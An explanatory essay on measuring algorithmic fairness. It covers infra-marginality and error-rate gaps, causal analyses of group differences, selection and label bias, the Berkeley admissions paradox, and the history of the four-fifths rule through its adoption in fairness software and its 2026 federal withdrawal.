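Suppose a bank knows each loan applicant's exact risk of default, given the answers on the application form, and refuses everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. Half of the applicants in each group have a 60 per cent risk. The other half have a 10 per cent risk in group A and a 30 per cent risk in group B. (Real default rates are much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) The table shows what happens with 100 applicants from each group.

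| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 30 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 20 | 20 |
| Approved, will default | 5 | 15 |
| Approved, will repay | 45 | 35 |
| True positive rate (defaulters refused) | 30/35 = 0.86 | 30/45 = 0.67 |
| False positive rate (good payers refused) | 20/65 = 0.31 | 20/55 = 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% |

The bank refuses everyone with a 60 per cent risk and approves everyone else, whichever group they belong to. An auditor who saw only the last three rows might miss this and conclude that the model works badly for group B. The gaps in those rows come entirely from the approved applicants, none of whom is near the cutoff. Fifty people with a 30 per cent risk include 15 future defaulters, and fifty people with a 10 per cent risk include five.

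Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. How the bank treats marginal applicants, those close to the cutoff, shows whether it holds two groups to different standards. Error rates average over all applicants, including those far from the cutoff. To raise group B's true positive rate to 0.86, the bank would have to refuse about 29 of the 50 applicants with a 30 per cent risk, and 20 of those 29 would have repaid.

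Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that an accurate model should normally produce such gaps, because risk is rarely distributed the same way in any two groups. They reanalysed court records from Broward County, Florida, where journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Police rearrested 21 per cent of the Black defendants and 12 per cent of the white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model and supposed that a judge would want to detain anyone with a risk above 25 per cent. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17 per cent and Black defendants above 31 per cent. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round,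 but its argument only makes sense in this order.) White defendants would then face a stricter standard than the judge thought right, and Black communities would get less protection if most violent crime happens within communities.

A model can have a higher false positive rate for one group even when its scores are just as informative about that group. In Broward County, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 75 per cent among white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. This lowered their false positive rate, but it matched the white rate only when the ranking was right 57 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

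The 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Goel and three others) gives an example from diabetes screening. In a national health survey, about 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, they would screen 81 per cent of Asian patients and 69 per cent of white patients. To screen 75 per cent of each group, they could raise the cutoff to 2.2 per cent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 per cent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some white patients would be tested unnecessarily. The revision also proves that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient produces neither equal selection rates nor equal false positive rates.

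The argument is limited because "correct" risks are only correct given the available information, and the bank may have asked the wrong questions. Suppose one more question would reveal that, of the 50 group B applicants with a 30 per cent risk, 20 really have a 60 per cent risk and 30 have a 10 per cent risk. The bank's accuracy for group B would rise from 65 to 69 per cent, but the gap in false positive rates would widen from 6 to 20 percentage points. The gap would therefore be a poor guide to whether the bank needed better information.

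The argument also assumes that an error does the same harm to anyone it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a policymaker might use a different cutoff for single parents, because detaining them does more harm. They also accept that past discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call a model unfair for measuring those differences accurately. That seems right about the model, but it doesn't settle what a court should do with the estimate.

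### Four ways in which groups differ

If error rates can differ without unfairness, an evaluator needs to know which measures should be equal. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the answer depends on how the groups differ. They draw causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, for two kinds of problem. In one, the features cause the outcome, as education affects income. In the other, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In each kind, groups can differ in two simple ways.

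- Under covariate shift, the groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same risk. The bank is an example, if the same answers on the form mean the same risk in both groups.
- Under outcome shift, the groups have the same features, but the same features go with different risks. One group may face some hazard that the data do not record.
- Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
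- Under presentation shift, it is equally common in both groups but looks different.

Pfohl and colleagues then consider the best possible model, one that returns the true outcome rate for people with the same values of the features it uses. If this model still shows a gap, more data or better training could not remove it. The table shows which properties the model is guaranteed to have in every group.

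| Difference between groups | Best model that ignores group membership | Best model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration | Calibration |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Calibration |
| Label shift | Equal error rates | Calibration |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Calibration |

Equal accuracy isn't guaranteed anywhere in the table. Equal error rates are guaranteed only under label shift when the model ignores group membership. When groups differ in several of these ways at once, only the calibration of the model that uses group membership is still guaranteed.

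The label shift row is the least intuitive. Suppose a test is positive for 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people in both groups, but half of the first group is ill and a tenth of the second is. A positive result then means an 89 per cent chance of illness in the first group and 47 per cent in the second. A doctor who takes group membership into account and treats everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of illness would treat the people who test positive in the first group and nobody in the second. The doctor's estimates would be right for both groups, but the true positive rate would be 80 per cent in the first and zero in the second.

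### When the data leave people out

All of this assumes that the data represent the people the organisation will use the model on. Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to be included in the data. It does little harm to calibration if inclusion depends only on group membership and on features the model uses. People with the same features and group membership then have the same risk whether or not they are in the data, so the best model that uses group membership stays calibrated for everyone.

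A model's risk estimates can be wrong when inclusion in the data depends on the outcome. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80 per cent of people who have the outcome and 40 per cent of those who don't. People with a true risk of 50 per cent would seem to have a risk of 67 per cent. The model would be wrong by the same amount in every group, so the groups could still be compared.

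In another simulation, inclusion in the data depends on group as well as outcome. The data include 80 per cent of people without the outcome in both groups, but half of people with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other. A true risk of 50 per cent would look like 38 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. A model trained on these data would underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in the second. If the evaluator tested it on data collected in the same way, it would appear perfectly calibrated. The evaluator could not detect the problem from the data alone and would need to know something about how people came to be included.

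### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues suggest supplementing the usual comparison with a weighted one. The evaluator picks a control variable $V$, such as the features, the outcome or the model's score. For each group $a$, everyone in the population gets a weight equal to the probability that a person with their value of $V$ belongs to that group:

$$w_i = P(A = a \mid V_i), \qquad M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A = a] - M_a.$$

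Here $m_i$ is the model's result for person $i$, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. $M_a$ is the model's performance on the whole population, weighted so that its mix of $V$ resembles the group's. If $T_a$ is zero, the difference in $V$ accounts for the difference in performance.

In the bank example with equal-sized groups, the weights for group B are 0 for applicants with a 10 per cent risk, 1 for those with a 30 per cent risk and 0.5 for those with a 60 per cent risk. Half of the weighted population has a 30 per cent risk and half has a 60 per cent risk. The bank's accuracy is 65 per cent both on this population and for group B, so $T_B$ is zero and the mix of risks explains the whole shortfall.

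A test of whether $T_a$ differs from zero is a conditional independence test. If $V$ is the features and the model ignores group membership, the test checks whether membership carries any information about the outcome that the features lack. If $V$ is the score, it checks whether the same score means the same risk in each group.

But a result of zero can be misleading. Only group B has applicants with a 30 per cent risk, so the weighted comparison compares them only with themselves, and would return zero even if the model were badly wrong about them. Pfohl and colleagues note the same problem whenever the groups' features barely overlap. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership also passes the test when the features are the control, however badly it fits. If the developers had too little data on the kinds of people common in group B, the test would count the resulting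 errors as an effect of the mix of features.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on two prediction tasks, using census data from California for 2013 to 2018. The first task was to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using data on about 950,000 people. The share earning more than that ranged from 20.0 per cent among Hispanic people to 50.4 per cent among white people. The second task was to predict whether someone on a low income had public health insurance, using data on about 730,000 people. The share with public insurance ranged from 28.6 per cent among Asian people to 50.7 per cent among Black people.

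In the income task, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved it only slightly, and differences in features explained more of the gaps in performance. In the insurance task, adding them improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally didn't explain the gaps. So the gaps had different causes in the two tasks, even though the data came from one census. Calibration errors were small in both tasks. In the income task, they mainly affected a mixed "Other" category of 8,910 people, and only fitting a separate model for each group corrected them. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the combined model fitted this category badly because the category was so small. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the tests can rule out some explanations but can't confirm one.

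### When equal numbers hide harm

A dishonest bank can ignore what it knows about individuals and still produce calibrated scores. Suppose the bank in the example lowers its cutoff to 40 per cent. If it uses the correct risks, its decisions stay the same, because nobody's risk lies between 30 and 60 per cent. But the bank then ignores its information about individuals in group B and gives them all the group's average risk, 45 per cent. It now refuses everyone in group B, including the 50 people in every hundred whose real risk is only 30 per cent. The scores are still calibrated, since 45 per cent of people with a score of 45 would default.

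Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this trick to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode can have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people. It could also do this by accident if it left useful information out of the model.

Leaving out group membership itself can have a similar effect. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied the same cutoff to both would hold women to a stricter standard.

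Researchers often test police searches for bias with the hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often, officers may be searching them on weaker evidence. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that this inference can be wrong. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is above 10 per cent. The hit rate is then 75 per cent for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers, even though officers apply the same standard to both.

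Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate officers' cutoffs for searching drivers and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. On average, officers seemed to search white drivers when the chance of finding contraband reached 15 per cent, and Black drivers when it reached 7 per cent. In Raleigh, 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers found contraband, against 13 per cent for white drivers, so comparing these hit rates would suggest bias against white drivers. The model put the cutoffs there at 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Officers reported seeing suspected contraband more often when they stopped Black drivers, and these easy cases may have raised the hit rate. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes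 that, by the same logic, hit rates can be equal even when officers apply different standards to each group.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcomes, such as when the hiring firm's recruiters undervalue older applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients, but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But on average,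 about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of referred patients who were Black from 18 to 47 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this cut the excess of untreated need, measured in chronic conditions, by 84 per cent. The case is now a standard warning against using a convenient outcome in place of the one that matters. It also shows how an outsider can detect label bias, since the researchers could use the diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records to check the scores against a better measure of need than cost.

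Such a check is rarely possible in criminal justice, because courts observe arrests and convictions, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that minorities who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit them, while arrests for violent crime roughly match what victims report. They therefore recommend predicting violent offences. Errors in the features are easier to handle, because a model can adjust for them if the outcome it is trained to predict is accurate. It cannot make a similar adjustment for errors in the outcome itself. For example, if police arrest Black drug sellers more often, a model with access to race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants.

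### Berkeley, 1973

The examples so far depend on how things were measured. In the most famous case of a gap that disappears on closer analysis, the records were good, and people still disagree about what they mean. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. With nearly 13,000 applicants, chance could not explain the difference. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) looked at departments separately, since each made its own decisions, and found no general pattern of bias against women. The figures for the six largest departments show why.

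| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, while more than 90 per cent of the women applied to the other four. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. If men and women had each applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants, and each department had kept its admission rates for men and for women, 39 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women would have got in. The calculation uses the same idea as Pfohl and colleagues' weighted evaluation,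 with department as the control variable.

The comparison within departments at Berkeley is good evidence that admissions committees did not generally favour men, but not that women had a fair chance of graduate study there. Bickel and colleagues blamed the overall gap on earlier stages of education, which they thought steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, often by leaving them with less mathematics. A university could also ask why it offered so few places in the subjects that women wanted. Comparing people within departments treats the choice of department as a legitimate reason for a difference in admission rates, and the admissions data can't show whether it was.

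The 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses an invented admissions process to make such judgements explicit. Race affects schooling, which affects both a student's preparation for college and their test score. A committee might accept differences that arise through preparation but reject those that arise because wealthier schools coach students for the test. It would then ask whether its decisions would stay the same if a student's race changed along the objectionable path only. This is path-specific fairness. (Whether it makes sense to treat race as a cause at all is a separate dispute.)

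The idea addresses the right moral question but is hard to apply. The committee sees only the test score, which reflects both preparation and coaching. Under a strict version of the rule, the committee may have no option but to admit everyone with the same probability, however well prepared they are. Regoli and colleagues list both the choice of acceptable justifications and the assumed causal structure among the questions that society has yet to answer. Lawyers face a related problem when they ask whether a business necessity excuses a disparity.

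### Can causal assumptions explain anything away?

An organisation could excuse an unfair gap by controlling for the wrong variables. Suppose the hiring firm finds that its model is less accurate for applicants over 60, and then controls for the year they left school. That year is nearly equivalent to age, so older applicants would be compared almost entirely with each other, and the gap would vanish. Less blatant choices, such as previous salary, could look like ordinary qualifications but carry earlier discrimination into the comparison. Pfohl and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their work, *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), that inappropriate control variables can produce misleading results.

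The data often don't show which assumptions are right. Simoiu and colleagues construct two imaginary towns with identical statistics. In both, police search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39 and 44 per cent. In the first town, officers search red drivers who have at least a 30 per cent chance of carrying contraband, but blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35 per cent, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is still 30 per cent for red drivers but 25 per cent for blue drivers, so officers discriminate against blue drivers.

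Their model of North Carolina avoids this problem only by adding assumptions about how the chance of carrying contraband varies among drivers of each race in each department. The model reproduced search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and hit rates to within about 3 percentage points. They also still found the gap between white and Black drivers in simulations where officers' cutoffs varied from stop to stop. These checks make the finding more credible, but a model can fit the observed rates well and still be wrong about the cutoffs.

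One reply is that a raw comparison makes causal assumptions too. Anyone who treats every gap in error rates as unfair assumes that a fair process would produce equal rates, which it usually wouldn't in the bank example. To be reassured by equal rates, one has to assume that the outcomes are accurate and that the data leave out nobody who matters. Drawing a causal graph at least makes these assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them.

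Some of the assumptions can also be tested. If a firm claims that older applicants differ only in their qualifications, an evaluator with representative data and a trustworthy record of the outcome can check whether age still predicts the outcome among people with the same qualifications. In California, a similar check found evidence against such a claim for health insurance. A firm that wants to keep using a suspicious feature can also show what it gains by doing so. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes a way to calculate how much predictive performance a model loses when its developers block a particular causal path. If the loss is tiny, the firm has a weak case for keeping that path.

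These replies answer the case for looking at raw gaps alone, but they do little about a firm that picks its own controls after seeing the results. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing controls from knowledge of the setting and reporting the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. This helps because readers can then see how much of the gap the controls removed. It would help more if the firm had to name its controls before the audit, and if someone who stood to lose from a bad choice, such as a representative of older applicants, had a say in them.

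## The four-fifths rule, its origin, its spread and its withdrawal

If a gap remains after the firm has chosen its controls honestly, it still has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Many organisations take their threshold from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice has an "adverse impact" on the group with the lower selection rate. The regulators meant the rule as a rough guide to which employers they should examine more closely. Software developers later used it as a fairness test for models of every kind, and in 2026 the US government began to withdraw it.

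### From California to the federal guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, but it left employers unsure about written tests, which many used and which often screened out more Black applicants than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled on a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that Title VII forbade such barriers even if the company had not intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this theory of liability disparate impact.

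The ruling set no figure for how unequal the results had to be, but California soon did. The state's Fair Employment Practice Commission had assembled a committee of 32 professionals to advise it on testing. According to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), the committee drew up the rule in 1971, and the commission published it in its October 1972 guidelines.

Several federal agencies had meanwhile issued guidelines that disagreed with one another. In 1978 four of them jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, with the same figure of four-fifths. They were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Justice and Labor. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest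 rate. Age isn't on the list, so the rule would not cover the hiring firm's age bands. (Since 2005 the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims about age, but under a different statute.)

Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies never intended the ratio to be decisive. The agencies called it a "rule of thumb" and wrote exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 could still show adverse impact if the difference was both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not show adverse impact if it was based on small numbers, or if a special recruitment effort had changed who applied.

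The recruitment exception addresses a flaw in the ratio. Suppose an employer hires 30 per cent of its male applicants and 30 per cent of its female applicants, or 15 of 50 women. It then advertises widely to women and hires 30 of the 150 who apply. The employer now hires twice as many women, but its impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.67.

The rule's many qualifications make it harder to apply than it looks. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) credits the rule with "arithmetic directness" but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

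### What a low ratio triggered

An employer with a ratio below 0.8 could still be within the law, but it had to validate its selection procedure by producing evidence that the procedure picks people who can do the job. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, an official set of questions and answers, explains that a process with an adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in some other way under federal law. A fire department whose strength test passed women at half the rate of men could therefore keep the test if strength predicted job performance. A department with a ratio of 0.85 usually didn't have to validate its test, even if the test didn't predict performance at all.

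Employers could validate a test in three ways. They could show with data that scores predict job performance. They could show that the test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Or they could show that it measures a characteristic that matters for the job.

The agencies normally examined the separate steps of a selection process only if the process as a whole had an adverse impact. They made exceptions for steps that courts had widely found unrelated to the job, such as height requirements or a ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record.

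Validation was technical and expensive, so employers had good reason to avoid it by staying above 0.8. This gave the figure much more influence than a rule of thumb normally has. Raghavan and Kim report that scholars and advocates on all sides criticised it immediately. After the 1970s the federal government did less about systemic employment discrimination and relied less on the ratio in its own enforcement.

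### Why courts preferred significance tests

Private plaintiffs and civil rights groups brought most of the cases that shaped disparate impact law. Congress wrote its three-step procedure into Title VII in 1991.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. This is the prima facie case, and it usually rests on statistics.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
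3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, which the employer refuses to adopt.

The four-fifths rule could matter only at the first step. Even there, the courts mostly wanted to know whether chance could explain the gap, which they could not determine from a ratio.

The test of two or three standard deviations came from a case about juries, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Mexican Americans made up 79 per cent of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over eleven years. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the actual number was about 29 standard deviations too low. The Supreme Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two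 standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5 per cent level of significance, and three to about 0.3 per cent.

To compare two selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants, one divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the share of all applicants whom the employer selected. The result is the number of standard deviations between the observed gap and zero.

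Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that each hire 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. Firm 1 has 100 applicants of each sex, and Firm 2 has ten of each. If Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. The table adds two invented firms for comparison. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

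| Firm | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Firm 1 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Firm 3 | 45 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Firm 4 | 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 | below 0.0001 |

Raghavan and Kim rightly call the disparity at Firm 1 "clearly more meaningful" than the one at Firm 2, but even Firm 1's disparity is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Fisher's exact test, which courts also use and is better suited to small samples, gives it a p-value of about 0.14. A plaintiff with only these figures would probably struggle at the first step, although the ratio is far below 0.8. If an employer was equally likely to hire men and women, and hired about a quarter of 100 applicants of each sex, the ratio would still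 fall below 0.8 in one direction or the other roughly a third of the time.

Firm 4 passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap between its hiring rates for men and women. If it had hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 300 more women.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court's leading opinion noted technical criticism of the four-fifths rule and described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Federal appeals courts took a similar view. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is the clearest example. Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3 per cent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3 per cent of white ones. Nearly everyone passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. The appeals court held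 that the statistically significant difference was enough for a prima facie case, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the later steps.

Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail the test, and those who failed could lose their jobs. A ratio of pass rates barely reflects this difference in failure rates.

Raghavan and Kim report that courts have no fixed rule, because statistical significance depends heavily on the amount of data. Courts weigh the size of a gap together with its statistical significance, and some ask separately whether the gap has practical significance. A ratio below 0.8 has sometimes been enough for a prima facie case, but it is not always enough, and a case can be made without it.

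### How 0.8 became a software default

Computer scientists wanted a definition of fairness that a program could check. In 2015 Feldman and colleagues published one, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{minority group})}{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{majority group})} \leq 0.8.$$

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how this formula differs from the federal text. The regulators generally treated a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, but the formula treats it as the definition. The federal rule concerned employment decisions and groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity, while the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision and any attribute that divides people in two. The formula also compares the minority with the majority, whereas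 the Guidelines compare each group with whichever has the highest rate. If an employer selects 40 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the majority, the ratio is 0.5 under the Guidelines, well below the four-fifths limit, but 2 under the formula, which is above it.

Developers then built the figure into free software. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested 0.8 as a threshold. The seventh, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold and called its measure the "selection rate ratio". They also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 0.8 from IBM's AI Fairness 360 instead. The documentation for another tool, Audit-AI, wrongly described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". In 2023 the EEOC reminded employers that the ratio was only a rule of thumb for hiring software too,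 and no substitute for a significance test.

Some tools apply the four-fifths figure to measures other than selection rates. Aequitas, which had more than 80,000 downloads at the time of the survey, passed an audit if a group's false positive rate was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8. The R package fairmodels uses the same limits by default for five measures, including accuracy and the false positive rate.

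The same limits can be very lax for one measure and very strict for another. Model A from the hiring example is 80 per cent accurate for applicants over 60 and 91 per cent accurate for those under 30, a ratio of 0.88, so it passes. But its error rates for the same groups are 20 and 9 per cent, a ratio of 2.2, which is far outside the limits. A model with false positive rates of 1 and 1.5 per cent would also fail, although the groups differ by only five errors per thousand people. Arguments for 0.8 as a limit on hiring rates therefore don't carry over to these other measures.

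Watkins and colleagues object most strongly to the ratio's name, "disparate impact", which people now also use for a body of law and for a court's finding that someone has broken it. A developer whose model passes the "disparate impact" check could easily conclude that the model is legal. The software can't establish that, because it has no information about which pool of applicants a court would use for comparison, whether the employer has a good reason for the practice, or whether a less harmful alternative exists.

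They go too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding, since Raghavan and Kim cite two cases in which a low ratio was enough for the first step. The stronger complaint is about what the ratio leads developers to do. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The firms present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. It may well reduce some gaps, but its main effect may be to make lawsuits harder, because a plaintiff who can't show a disparity never reaches the question of whether the model has any merit.

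The four-fifths check may not match the way an employer uses the model. Many models rank applicants, and an employer may work down the list until someone accepts an offer. A vendor can choose a cutoff at which two groups pass at similar rates even though most of one group ranks below most of the other. An employer that hires from the top of the list would then select the two groups at very different rates.

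### New York City requires the ratio without a threshold

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a lawsuit.

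Some tools score applicants without selecting or rejecting anyone. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If two equally large groups have average scores half a standard deviation apart, as in the earlier test example, about 60 per cent of the higher-scoring group and 40 per cent of the lower-scoring group will be above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. But an employer whose cutoff admitted only the top 5 per cent of the higher-scoring group would have an actual ratio of 0.32. The published ratio can therefore greatly understate the disparity in a very selective employer's hiring.

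For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or has no such tool.

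The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Complaints were always likely to be rare, since rejected applicants usually cannot tell that software was involved. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

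Disclosure without a threshold avoids the arbitrary 0.8 cutoff, but it helps only if employers disclose their results and someone acts on them.

### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional.

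The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricts the government from discriminating by race, the government may not pressure employers into doing so either. The Office thinks that disparate impact liability creates such pressure, because virtually every employment practice has unequal results for some group. An employer who could be sued over any gap has a reason to take race into account in its decisions until the gap closes.

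Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city violated Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination by doing so.

The Office would keep disparate impact law only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related from the start. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that produced a smaller gap, worked just as well and cost no more.

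The opinion focuses on the duty to validate and doesn't discuss the figure of 0.8. It criticizes the Guidelines for listing 34 essential items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts performance, 19 for a study of whether it represents the job, and 25 for a study of whether it measures a relevant characteristic. It leaves age-based disparate impact claims untouched, since the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race.

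A group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, even without intent. In their view, the Supreme Court has long applied the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact together without finding a constitutional conflict. They accuse the Office of relying heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and on a 2026 ruling about the racial make-up of voting districts, a very different subject, and of offering no evidence that employers make race-based decisions under this pressure. They warn that employers would be free to adopt untested AI tools, since disparate impact law is one of the few legal reasons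 to test them.

The former officials seem to have the better argument on the wording of the statute. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A presumption that most practices are job-related relieves the employer of much of that burden.

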